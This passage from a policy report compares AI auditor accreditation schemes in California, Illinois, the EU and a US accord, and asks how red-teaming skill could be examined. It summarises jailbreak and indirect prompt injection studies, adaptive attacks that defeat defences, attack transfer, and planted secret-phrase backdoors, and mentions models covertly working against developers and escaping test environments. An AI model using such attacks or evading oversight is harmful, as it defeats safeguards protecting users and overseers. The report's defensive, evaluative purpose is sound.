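| Who needs status | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit | Nobody; auditors may apply to become independent verification organisations | Nobody; large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year |
| Competence | The audit team must have the necessary knowledge and skills between them | Qualifications, expert staff, and suitable benchmarks and methods | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
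| Independence | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work; a 12-month gap for the client's former staff who were responsible for the subject | No dependence on the client's management or operations; no payment by results | No financial interest by either side in the other; no payment by results |
| Who decides | The state's Government Operations Agency keeps the register | The same agency designates organisations | The developer |
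| How status is lost | Removal, after written notice and a chance to correct the fault or contest the decision | Suspension or termination, under procedures the agency must write | There is no status to lose |
| When duties begin | 1 January 2029 | The agency's criteria are due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| Is competence examined? | No, the register records declarations | Yes, at least on paper | No, the developer judges it |

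#### California's register

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A firm that attacks a bank's chatbot to look for weaknesses probably wouldn't need to register, but one that attacks a frontier model to check whether its safeguards match the developer's legally required safety framework might need to. The agency can adopt regulations, which would be a good way to settle such cases.

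Under AB 1405, an applicant supplies its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. The agency publishes this information and issues a registration number. The bill doesn't require the agency to check that explanation first, so the tester in Leung's complaint, who runs stock jailbreaks, could register by honestly describing a poor method.

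The duty to assign a competent team is legally binding, but the agency would usually learn of a breach only if someone complained. The auditor's staff might complain, since AB 1405 protects employees who report their firm, but a client who has just received a flattering audit is less likely to. Each audit report must disclose what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its access, but the report goes to the client and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

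Registered auditors must display their registration number in all their advertising. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers will probably see the number far more often than the disclaimer.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants separately. An accountancy firm that follows its profession's standards counts as meeting the independence and competence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against it. Those standards require competence, but a board that licenses accountants may not be able to tell a good evaluation of a frontier model from a bad one.

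#### California's voluntary tier

SB 813 comes closest of the three laws to examining competence. An auditor applying to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and any documents the agency needs to verify them. Leung's tester would have to defend the stock prompts to a reviewer, and a reviewer who knew the field should reject them. California hasn't yet shown that it can recruit such reviewers. SB 813 doesn't require applicants to attack a model under observation, though the agency could add a practical test when it writes the criteria.

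It is hard to predict whether METR or Apollo Research could qualify as an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But another clause says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. Specialists in measuring dangerous capabilities will not know whether they can register until the agency reconciles these provisions.

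Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies. The article still gives January 2029 as the start of the ban on unregistered auditors.

#### Compulsory audits in Illinois

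SB 315 requires audits of developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

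These rights are stronger than those most outside evaluators have now. But Illinois keeps no list of approved auditors, and the developer paying for the audit is the first to judge whether an auditor has the required experience. A large consultancy could arguably meet that requirement by having once employed a few people who understand frontier safety.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect one level 2 audit to cost. Publishing the audit report may be a better deterrent, because the report must list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods.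 Outside experts can then criticise a poor choice of auditor, if the redactions leave enough to read.

The ban on financial interests is also open to argument, because SB 315's definitions don't include the term. It would presumably apply to an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it might not apply to Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. California's rule would be more likely to apply to Accenture, because it covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence.

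Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors. A developer could fill that gap by hiring an IVO vetted by California, which does not itself require audits. However, California's criteria are not due until the day Illinois audits begin, so the first audits will benefit only if the executive order speeds up that work.

### Systems and models in the EU

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) provides for one group of outside assessors for high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, and has different arrangements for general-purpose models. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, adds another group of assessors.

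| | Notified bodies | Experts under Article 92 | External evaluators under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they assess | Some high-risk AI systems | General-purpose models | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Competence | Permanent access to staff who know the relevant AI systems, data and legal requirements | Particular expertise in AI, and the ability to work accurately and objectively | Expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models |
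| Independence | From the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | From every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | From the developer |
| Who decides | A national authority | The European Commission | The developer |
| How status is lost | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal | The Commission need not appoint them again | There is no status to lose |
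| When the rules began | August 2025 | August 2026 | August 2025 |
| Is competence examined? | Yes | Yes, when the Commission selects them | Not by a public body |

#### Notified bodies

EU product law has used notified bodies for decades. They are organisations, often private companies, that a member state authorises to check products such as medical devices before sale. An organisation applying to do this for AI describes the kinds of system it wants to assess and gives evidence that it meets the AI Act's requirements. That evidence can be a certificate from the national accreditation body, so the EU's public authorisation can rely on the international accreditation system. Other member states and the Commission can object before the applicant starts work as a notified body.

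An authority that suspects a notified body of falling short must investigate and hear its side. Depending on how serious the failure is, the authority then restricts the designation to fewer activities, suspends it or withdraws it. The body has 10 days to tell its clients about the change. The authority must also identify unsound certificates and have them suspended or withdrawn. After a withdrawal, other certificates can remain valid for nine months if the authorities see no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems. The Commission can also investigate, and can remove a designation if the member state won't act.

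California's laws have no comparable provision for the past work of auditors who are removed. AB 1405 has no procedure for telling clients who relied on a bad audit whether to repeat it.

A notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, and in some circumstances it can obtain access to the trained model. But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. Biometric systems are the main exception, though a provider that fully applies recognised standards can choose to assess those itself too. The duties on high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

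Notified bodies do not assess frontier models themselves. If a company built a language model into a medical device, a notified body might examine how the device behaved with patients, but it would have no reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

#### Who counts as qualified to test a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents leave doubts, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. This solves the problem of developers choosing their own examiners. But the power applies to investigations of particular models and doesn't create a standing list of evaluation firms that buyers could consult.

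Routine outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which calls an evaluator "adequately qualified" if it has significant expertise in the risk in question, is skilled and experienced in evaluating models, has appropriate information security, and has agreed to protect any confidential business information it needs. For a test of biological risk, these criteria would rightly favour SecureBio over a security company that is good only at jailbreaks.

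However, nobody certifies that an evaluator is adequately qualified. The developer applies the definition itself, and the Code lets it go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and fails to appoint a qualified one. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could avoid outside testing by setting an unreasonably high standard and reporting that nobody met it, or get an easy test by setting a low standard and hiring a friendly evaluator. The AI Office can challenge either decision, but only after the developer has made it. A public list of evaluators who met the definition for each risk would make both kinds of abuse harder.

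### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, although it was described at the signing as "morally binding".

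The accord has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. It does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves.

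People at two audit firms have criticised the accord, even though it includes a promise to hire auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's treatment of independent assessment a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from A-LIGN, calls for rules to stop careless auditors undercutting careful ones. Both firms sell accredited assurance, so they would gain from such rules. The point about undercutting is still right, because buyers who can't judge quality tend to choose on price.

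Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies finish the standards for the controls being audited.

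OpenAI had already announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and said the work supported its commitments under the accord. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

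Apollo and METR are credible choices, which suggests that companies, and not only governments, can find competent evaluators. But OpenAI chose them under unusual scrutiny, after its agents breached Hugging Face and in the same week that California sued it. A company under less scrutiny could choose weaker evaluators and still keep its promise. The accord's third layer can also operate loosely. Goodfire, for example, will analyse models during training to help debug them, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and AB 1405 would bar an auditor from later reviewing a system it had materially helped to develop.

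### Fathom's case for independent verification organisations

The idea behind SB 813 was more ambitious than the law that passed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* lists Fathom, an American AI policy non-profit, as the source of the bill. Fathom argues that legislatures revise rules slowly and that public agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. It would have the government decide what risks are acceptable and authorise private independent verification organisations (IVOs) to work out how to test for them. IVOs could update their methods quickly and would compete to develop better ones, and the government could remove any IVO that did bad work.

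Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed a similar division of labour in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), but with governments requiring companies to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. Fathom instead wanted developers to volunteer, so its proposal offered them protection in court.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early draft of the bill that would have given civil immunity for harms from certified AI. Under another early draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The approved organisations could also have decertified a model that no longer met their requirements.

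The enacted law keeps little of this protection. An auditor's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers therefore have much less reason to hire an IVO, and Fathom's market may not develop unless customers or other states ask for IVOs. The legislature was still right to cut the protection back. If a lenient IVO could make a developer hard to sue, its mistakes would leave injured people without compensation, and California has not yet shown that it can tell lenient IVOs from strict ones.

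### Capture

Fathom's model depends on the government noticing when an IVO is too lenient with its clients. SB 813 lets IVOs charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But a developer can still switch to another IVO after a harsh assessment, so competition might reward leniency as easily as better methods.

Serious incidents are too rare for an agency to judge IVOs by how often their clients have them. Suppose each client of a strict IVO has a 1% chance of a serious incident every year, and each client of a lenient one has a 3% chance. If both IVOs serve five clients for three years, and incidents are independent, the strict IVO has an 86% chance of having no client incidents and the lenient one has a 63% chance. The agency would have to inspect the IVOs' work instead, for example by having a second team repeat some of the tests, and SB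 813 doesn't require that.

Developers may also influence the criteria. The agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups, and must consider standards written by AI auditors and developers. It needs their knowledge, but it could limit their influence by publishing each proposed criterion with its proposer's name. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. Their support might mean that the law demands too little of them, or that they would do such audits anyway and want their competitors to bear the same cost.

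### Conflicting state rules

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. For developers, the problem looks modest so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the California and New York laws in its definitions, thresholds and structure. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this shared model as the basis for a national standard. Illinois will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted, provided that the rule requires equivalent outside audits.

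AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for ten years, while SB 315 lets a developer forbid them to copy, retain or remove its materials. An auditor who wanted to satisfy both states with a single audit would have to negotiate an exception, perhaps by having the developer store a sealed copy that regulators could open. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable, which reduces duplication but doesn't resolve this conflict.

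### Legal duties that arrive before standards

According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405 that the bill was premature because no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but her criticism fits the enacted law quite well. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so this provision requires little of them where such standards are unavailable.

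A later draft of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced ones for safety, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The enacted law drops the commission and has the agency identify existing standards. This is cheaper, and reasonable where good standards exist, but there is not yet an agreed way to measure a model's resistance to attack.

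This problem is more serious in Illinois, because its audits are compulsory. SB 315 calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the most definite thing an auditor will have to check is the developer's own safety framework. A developer could promise in its framework to delay any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, define "expert-level" so strictly that no model is likely to reach it, and receive a clean audit for keeping its promise.

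Supporters of requiring audits before standards exist usually argue that standards don't appear until someone needs them. The Digital Services Act gives this some support, since its compulsory audits began when firms still had to write their own criteria for algorithms. CHECK also shows that a strict requirement can push testers to get qualifications. Illinois has given auditors until 2028, which is enough time to agree on some basics, such as what access an auditor needs and how it should report a test that found nothing. The state could make the first audits more useful by requiring each auditor to publish its criteria and the reasons for them, so that auditors in the second year could adopt the best ones.

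## Whether skill at attacking AI systems can be defined and tested

California's agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for the auditors it approves. Criteria for attack work have to specify what a good attacker can do that a poor one can't, and how an examiner would tell the two apart. Without this, a scheme can check a firm's insurance, contracts and record-keeping, but not its skill at attacking AI systems, which is mostly what buyers pay for.

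A proficiency test for a food laboratory shows what a competence standard needs. The laboratory is given a definite task, such as counting the bacteria in a sample. The organiser prepared the sample, so there is a reference answer. The laboratory passes if its count is within a set distance of that answer, and any two examiners would score the same count the same way. All four features are hard to achieve in a test of AI red teaming.

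Red-teaming is often open-ended. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents in a live laboratory, hoping to find failures nobody had foreseen. An examiner could check whether they kept good notes, but couldn't score them on the share of failures they found, because nobody knows how many there were to find.

Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report an exercise in which government AI institutes had two models try each of 79 hacking puzzles ten times. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others. The models were the attackers in that exercise, but results also vary when a model is under attack. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*,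 warn that an attack success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, and they suggest averaging several runs.

An exam also goes out of date when developers release new models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in hiding instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). They then re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the drop is probably because nobody had practised on the newer model, but an examiner who reused old questions would have the same problem.

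Finally, experts disagree about what counts as harm. An earlier study tested whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities, and reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models in this category. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines ten of the prompts used. Complying with one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A candidate could therefore score many successes on prompts like these without getting a model to do anything wrong.

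### The same model, different results

These problems matter more because competent testers often get different numbers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against one defence, a language model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its data, rose from 2% to 96%.

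The designers of these defences had generally tested them against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack software that they hadn't adapted. A testing firm that did the same could give a client a clean report in good faith. Nasr and colleagues are specialists and assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, so an ordinary firm might not match their results, but a determined attacker might.

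Other choices can change the result as much as the attack does.

| What the testers measured | One choice | Another choice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence | A fixed attack: 0% | A search that adapts to the model's replies: 75% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B, under two rival attack methods | One answer per request: 31% | The best of 392 answers per request: 89% | *Comparison requires valid measurement* |
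| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Every harmful action counts: about 16% | The agent must also hide the action from its user: 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 13 models in one competition | Successes per attempt: 3.2% | Successes per attack that contestants submitted for judging: 12.8% | Calculated from Dziemian and colleagues |

The study that reported the Llama figures concluded that the method with the 89% rate was more effective. It may be, but the comparison can't establish this. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers is harmful.

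*Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a related experiment that sent plain harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised jailbreak methods had scored 88% in another study of that model, though with a different grader. An examiner who counts successes without limiting attempts will therefore reward repetition at least as much as skill.

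The grader can also make different kinds of mistakes on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and an automated grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the mistakes differ, the measured success rates could still be 46% and 60%. A firm that validated its grader on one client's model therefore has to check it again on the next client's model.

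Seah and colleagues found that giving the models extra instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect on their results in the government institutes' hacking puzzles. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process hardly helped. Running each puzzle five times reduced the uncertainty about as much as running it ten times. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect. This suggests that a standard could specify a few choices, like the tasks, the number of attempts, the definition of success and the grader, and leave the rest to the tester. But the exercise covered only two models, so these results may not hold for others.

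### Some testers are much better than others

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. They could compare the contestants with their automated search on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. For each combination, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

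The best individual and the software differed by about two combinations, which is too few to show that the person was better. People also put more effort into some combinations than others. Still, the result suggests that a certificate in attack skill should at least require testers to beat freely available software on the same targets, since a client could otherwise use the software instead. It also supports assessing teams as well as individuals, because even the best individual missed about a quarter of the targets that the crowd broke.

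In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, and a few of them had a disproportionate influence on the results. The organisers looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and tasks. They found five, four of which each came from a single person. Persistence may explain some of this, because contestants could repeat a favourite approach as often as they liked, but finding an attack that works on several companies' models probably takes more than persistence.

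A contestant's raw success rate is a poor measure of skill. In one of the challenges that Nasr and colleagues set, 9.3% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a protective filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter is unlikely to make a model that much easier to attack. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had learned from attacking the unfiltered one first.

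Success rates also depend on the type of attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Direct attacks, which contestants typed to the model, succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks, which reached the model through other material it read. A pass mark of 20% that would be lenient in an exam on indirect attacks would therefore be very hard to reach in an exam on direct ones.

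Competitions seem better at ranking models than people. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and that the success rate of attacks on a model had no clear link to the number of attackers. Differences between individual attackers matter less in a crowd of that size, but an examiner needs to measure them.

The closest thing to an exam is a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 people attempted the contest's 11 set challenges. About 98% solved the introductory one, but only about 34% solved the last. An examiner would want this kind of spread, because easy questions check the basics and hard ones identify the best candidates.

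However, every challenge in such a contest has a known goal, and contestants know that a solution exists. On a real job, the tester must decide what is worth attacking and when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that hacking puzzles may measure only skill at puzzles applies to people as well as models.

### Joint tests by national AI institutes

An international network of government AI institutes has come closest to comparing laboratories. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint exercises. The third included hacking puzzles and also tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information.

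Singapore's institute ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Staff at the participating institutes judged the agents' runs, as did two other AI models. Depending on the language and the AI judge, the human and AI verdicts differed on 15% to 41% of tasks, and the AI judges were usually more lenient. This is a problem for firms that want to save money by using an AI grader, because a lenient grader makes the client's system look safer.

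The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other. Seah and colleagues report that one annotator might see harm in a run where another saw none, and that some were more willing than others to mark a run as impossible to judge. One disputed question was whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Experts could settle many such cases by agreeing on a verdict before the test, which the institutes recommend for next time.

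The exercise wasn't a proficiency test, nor was it meant to be. Singapore ran the models for the fraud and leakage tasks, so the results couldn't show whether another institute would have obtained the same ones. In the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU institutes each ran tests, but after a common baseline they varied different settings to study the methods. An organiser could turn this into a proficiency test by giving every institute the same frozen model and tasks, and keeping their results secret until all had finished.

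Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling results to writing tasks, but no record shows it running a model. Adan and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. An accreditor should likewise treat an institute's name on a joint report as weak evidence that it can carry out the whole test. A fair proficiency test would also have to give every participant enough computing power, or it would partly measure their budgets.

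### Scoring a proficiency test

Organisers of proficiency tests often score each laboratory with this formula:

E = (laboratory value − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

U is the expanded uncertainty, the margin either side of a result that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. U_lab is the margin on the laboratory's result, and U_ref is the margin on the reference value. A laboratory fails if E is above 1 or below −1, because its result is then further from the reference value than the two margins can reasonably explain.

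Suppose several laboratories run the same set of attacks on a frozen model. The organiser has made about 400 attempts and found a success rate of 20%, give or take 4 percentage points. One laboratory makes about 100 attempts and reports 32%, give or take 9. Dividing the 12-point difference by the square root of 9² + 4², which is about 9.85, gives an E of 1.22, so the laboratory fails. It may have a faulty grader, or it may count partial answers as successes. The score doesn't identify the cause, but it gives the laboratory a reason to investigate.

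A laboratory could pass under this formula by claiming a wider margin. If the same laboratory had claimed a margin of 12 points instead of 9, it would have passed with an E of 0.95. Organisers should therefore set a maximum margin.

This kind of test works when every laboratory runs the same attacks, because any large difference is then probably an error. It doesn't work for open-ended discovery, because nobody knows how many weaknesses a model has, so there is no reference value to put in the formula. The organiser could use the average of the laboratories' results, but that would only reward a laboratory for being typical.

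A proficiency test that scores laboratories against their consensus could fail the best attackers. If the test used the defence whose attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%, most laboratories might run the old fixed attacks and report about 2%. A laboratory that matched the 96% from Nasr and colleagues would then fail, although it was the only one to discover that the defence doesn't work.

A better way to test discovery is to pool every verified weakness that any laboratory finds and score each laboratory on its share of the pool, so that finding something new earns marks. The pool will still be incomplete, so a laboratory that finds 80% of it may have found much less than 80% of the weaknesses that exist.

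### Planting the flaws

Planted flaws give the examiner a correct answer to grade against, but an exam needs many of them. In the earlier example, ten were too few to separate a mediocre team from an excellent one, and twenty would still be too few.

Suppose the pass mark is 60% and a candidate finds 14 of 20 flaws, or 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion, runs from about 48% to 85%, so the examiner can't be confident that the candidate's true rate is above 60%. If the candidate finds 70 of 100 flaws, the interval runs from about 60% to 78%, and its lower end is just above the pass mark.

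Building 100 realistic flaws would be expensive, and at two hours per flaw, the exam would last five working weeks. The figure of 100 is also optimistic, because the Wilson interval assumes that the flaws are independent. If ten of them result from the same mistake in how an assistant checks its users, a candidate who understands that mistake may find all ten.

An examiner could keep the 20 flaws and require a score of 17, the lowest for which the whole interval lies above the 60% pass mark. But a tester who finds 80% of flaws on average would reach that score only about 41% of the time. If the examiner instead passes everyone who finds at least 12, a tester who finds half of the flaws on average will pass about 25% of the time.

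Most professional exams accept errors of this size, so the objection is less serious than it looks. Nobody expects a driving test to establish with 95% confidence that someone is a safe driver. A 20-flaw exam would still screen out most of the testers who can only run stock prompts, and repeating it every year with new flaws would gradually build a more reliable record. Its operators shouldn't claim that the results are more precise than they are.

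Whether planted flaws resemble real ones matters more. Flaws planted in an application can closely resemble real ones. For example, an examiner can build a bank's assistant that fails to check whether a customer owns an account, the kind of mistake developers make by accident. Flaws planted in a model's own safeguards are less realistic. A developer could train a model to stop refusing requests when a prompt contains a secret phrase, but natural weaknesses don't usually depend on one phrase, so a tester who missed it might still be excellent at finding natural weaknesses.

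Examiners could avoid this problem by using real weaknesses that other people have already found. For example, somebody has broken each of the 29 combinations that Nasr and colleagues studied. A frozen copy of those targets would make a reasonable exam with a known maximum score. The organisers would have to keep the successful attacks secret, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the 44 attacks that broke the most resistant model also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A candidate with a leaked copy of those attacks could pass an exam on most of the other models without any skill.

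Like planted flaws, these targets can't show whether a tester would be the first to find something new.

### Standards for methods and standards for people

Most writing on AI red teaming explains how to run a test but not how testers can prove they do it well.

In June 2024 the law firm Fenwick warned in *Developments Toward Standardizing AI 'Red Teaming'* that the lack of standard practices made it hard to compare the safety of AI systems objectively. It pointed to ARIA, a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was to include a red-teaming evaluation. The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI has a published overview, and its work on red teaming is at the draft stage. OWASP offers guidance on red-teaming generative AI.

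These documents are useful for examiners because agreed methods would make fixed-attack proficiency tests much easier to organise. If a standard fixed the number of attempts and the definition of success, two laboratories could no longer get 3.2% and 12.8% from the same results. But testers can follow a good method and still lack skill, and none of these documents sets a pass mark for a person or a firm. CREST's August standard does assess competence, though its public descriptions give no thresholds.

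People in the field seem to know that this is missing. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked possible projects. They ranked specifications for top-tier AI red teaming second for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important projects. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could benefit from such specifications, as they disclose. The ranking came from a wider group, so it is still fair evidence of demand.

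The project would adjust tests to the strength of the attacker the client is worried about. This is also a promising way to write a competence standard. An examiner can't certify that someone will find every flaw, but could certify that they have broken targets that resisted a named attack program or a crowd of a stated size.

### What examiners could test now

**Attacks on applications** can already be tested in a practical exam, because planted flaws can be realistic and scoring can be almost automatic. Dziemian and colleagues usually used a program to determine whether an agent had taken a harmful action, by checking which tools it had called. Examiners are much less likely to disagree about whether a mock bank's assistant transferred money than about whether a piece of text is harmful. The examiner should limit attempts, require candidates to repeat each successful attack, and include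 some attacks that require knowledge of ordinary software. The examiner should also mark the candidate's report, because clients need to be able to fix the flaws a tester finds.

**Audits of a developer's safety practices** depend less on attack skill, and examiners can borrow methods from accountancy. They could give candidates an invented company's documents with planted inconsistencies, such as a release approval dated before the test it relies on. They could also watch candidates conduct a real audit, to test whether they can interview staff and follow up evasive answers. These exams would suit audits that rely on documents, samples and interviews. Nobody could yet write a good exam for the deepest audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because the methods for those audits don't exist.

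Measuring dangerous capabilities takes skill both in running a fixed evaluation correctly and in getting the best performance out of a model. Examiners can already test the first skill by giving several laboratories the same frozen model and using the E score. They can't be sure that a laboratory has got a model's best performance, because nobody knows what that is. But if one laboratory gets a model to complete 60% of the tasks and another manages only 35%, the second laboratory has missed something, provided that the higher score is genuine. Scoring laboratories against the best verified result would therefore expose weak ones, though it would miss a failure that they all share. Such an exam would also need examiners who specialise in each subject.

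Defeating a model's safeguards is the hardest skill to test, though it is probably what most people think of first when they hear "red teaming". Examiners can check whether a candidate reproduces known attacks, counts attempts honestly and applies a definition of harm consistently. They can also set targets that many people have already broken. They can't yet measure how likely someone is to discover a new attack, so a certificate should list the models the holder broke, the number of attempts allowed and the date.

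## How status is suspended and withdrawn, and whether the sanction works

A certificate is more useful if the accreditor withdraws it from firms that no longer deserve it. The threat of losing it may also keep a firm careful between assessments. But this works only if the accreditor learns about bad work and is willing to act on it, and if losing the certificate harms the firm.

ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017) covers reduction as well as suspension and withdrawal. Reduction cancels accreditation for part of a firm's scope, and a suspension can also be partial. A laboratory accredited for both refusal-rate tests and attacks on applications could therefore lose accreditation for one and keep it for the other.

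UKAS's *Sanctions*, a guide for the organisations it accredits, distinguishes suspensions that UKAS imposes from voluntary ones. A laboratory might ask to be suspended because its only qualified tester has left. SADCAS's *Suspension, Reduction, Withdrawal and Reinstatement of Accredited Organizations*, the procedure of a southern African accreditation body, lists unpaid fees, a change of premises and the loss of approved signatories as grounds for imposed suspension, alongside failure to meet requirements. A firm that owes fees may still test well, so a buyer who hears of a suspension needs to know the reason.

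Accreditation bodies usually have discretion over sanctions, but the law can remove it. *Article 54 Administrative measures*, part of the EU's rules for firms that verify greenhouse-gas reports, requires an accreditation body to suspend a verifier or restrict the scope of its accreditation after a serious breach. An AI scheme could adopt the same rule for firms that invent results or conceal a model's escape from a test environment, which would make it harder to quietly excuse the scheme's largest member.

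### From a complaint to reinstatement

In a hypothetical case, UKAS has accredited a laboratory for the refusal-rate test described earlier, and a client complains that the laboratory's automated grader labels harmful answers as refusals. UKAS can raise the complaint at a surveillance visit or send assessors unannounced. The assessors read a sample of the transcripts and find that the client is right.

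The laboratory then gets a chance to replace the grader, recheck its results and send UKAS the evidence. If it does this promptly, it may keep its status. If it misses the deadline, or the fault is serious enough, UKAS can suspend its accreditation for that test. The laboratory must then tell its customers and stop issuing accredited reports from the test, and UKAS adds the laboratory to a public list.

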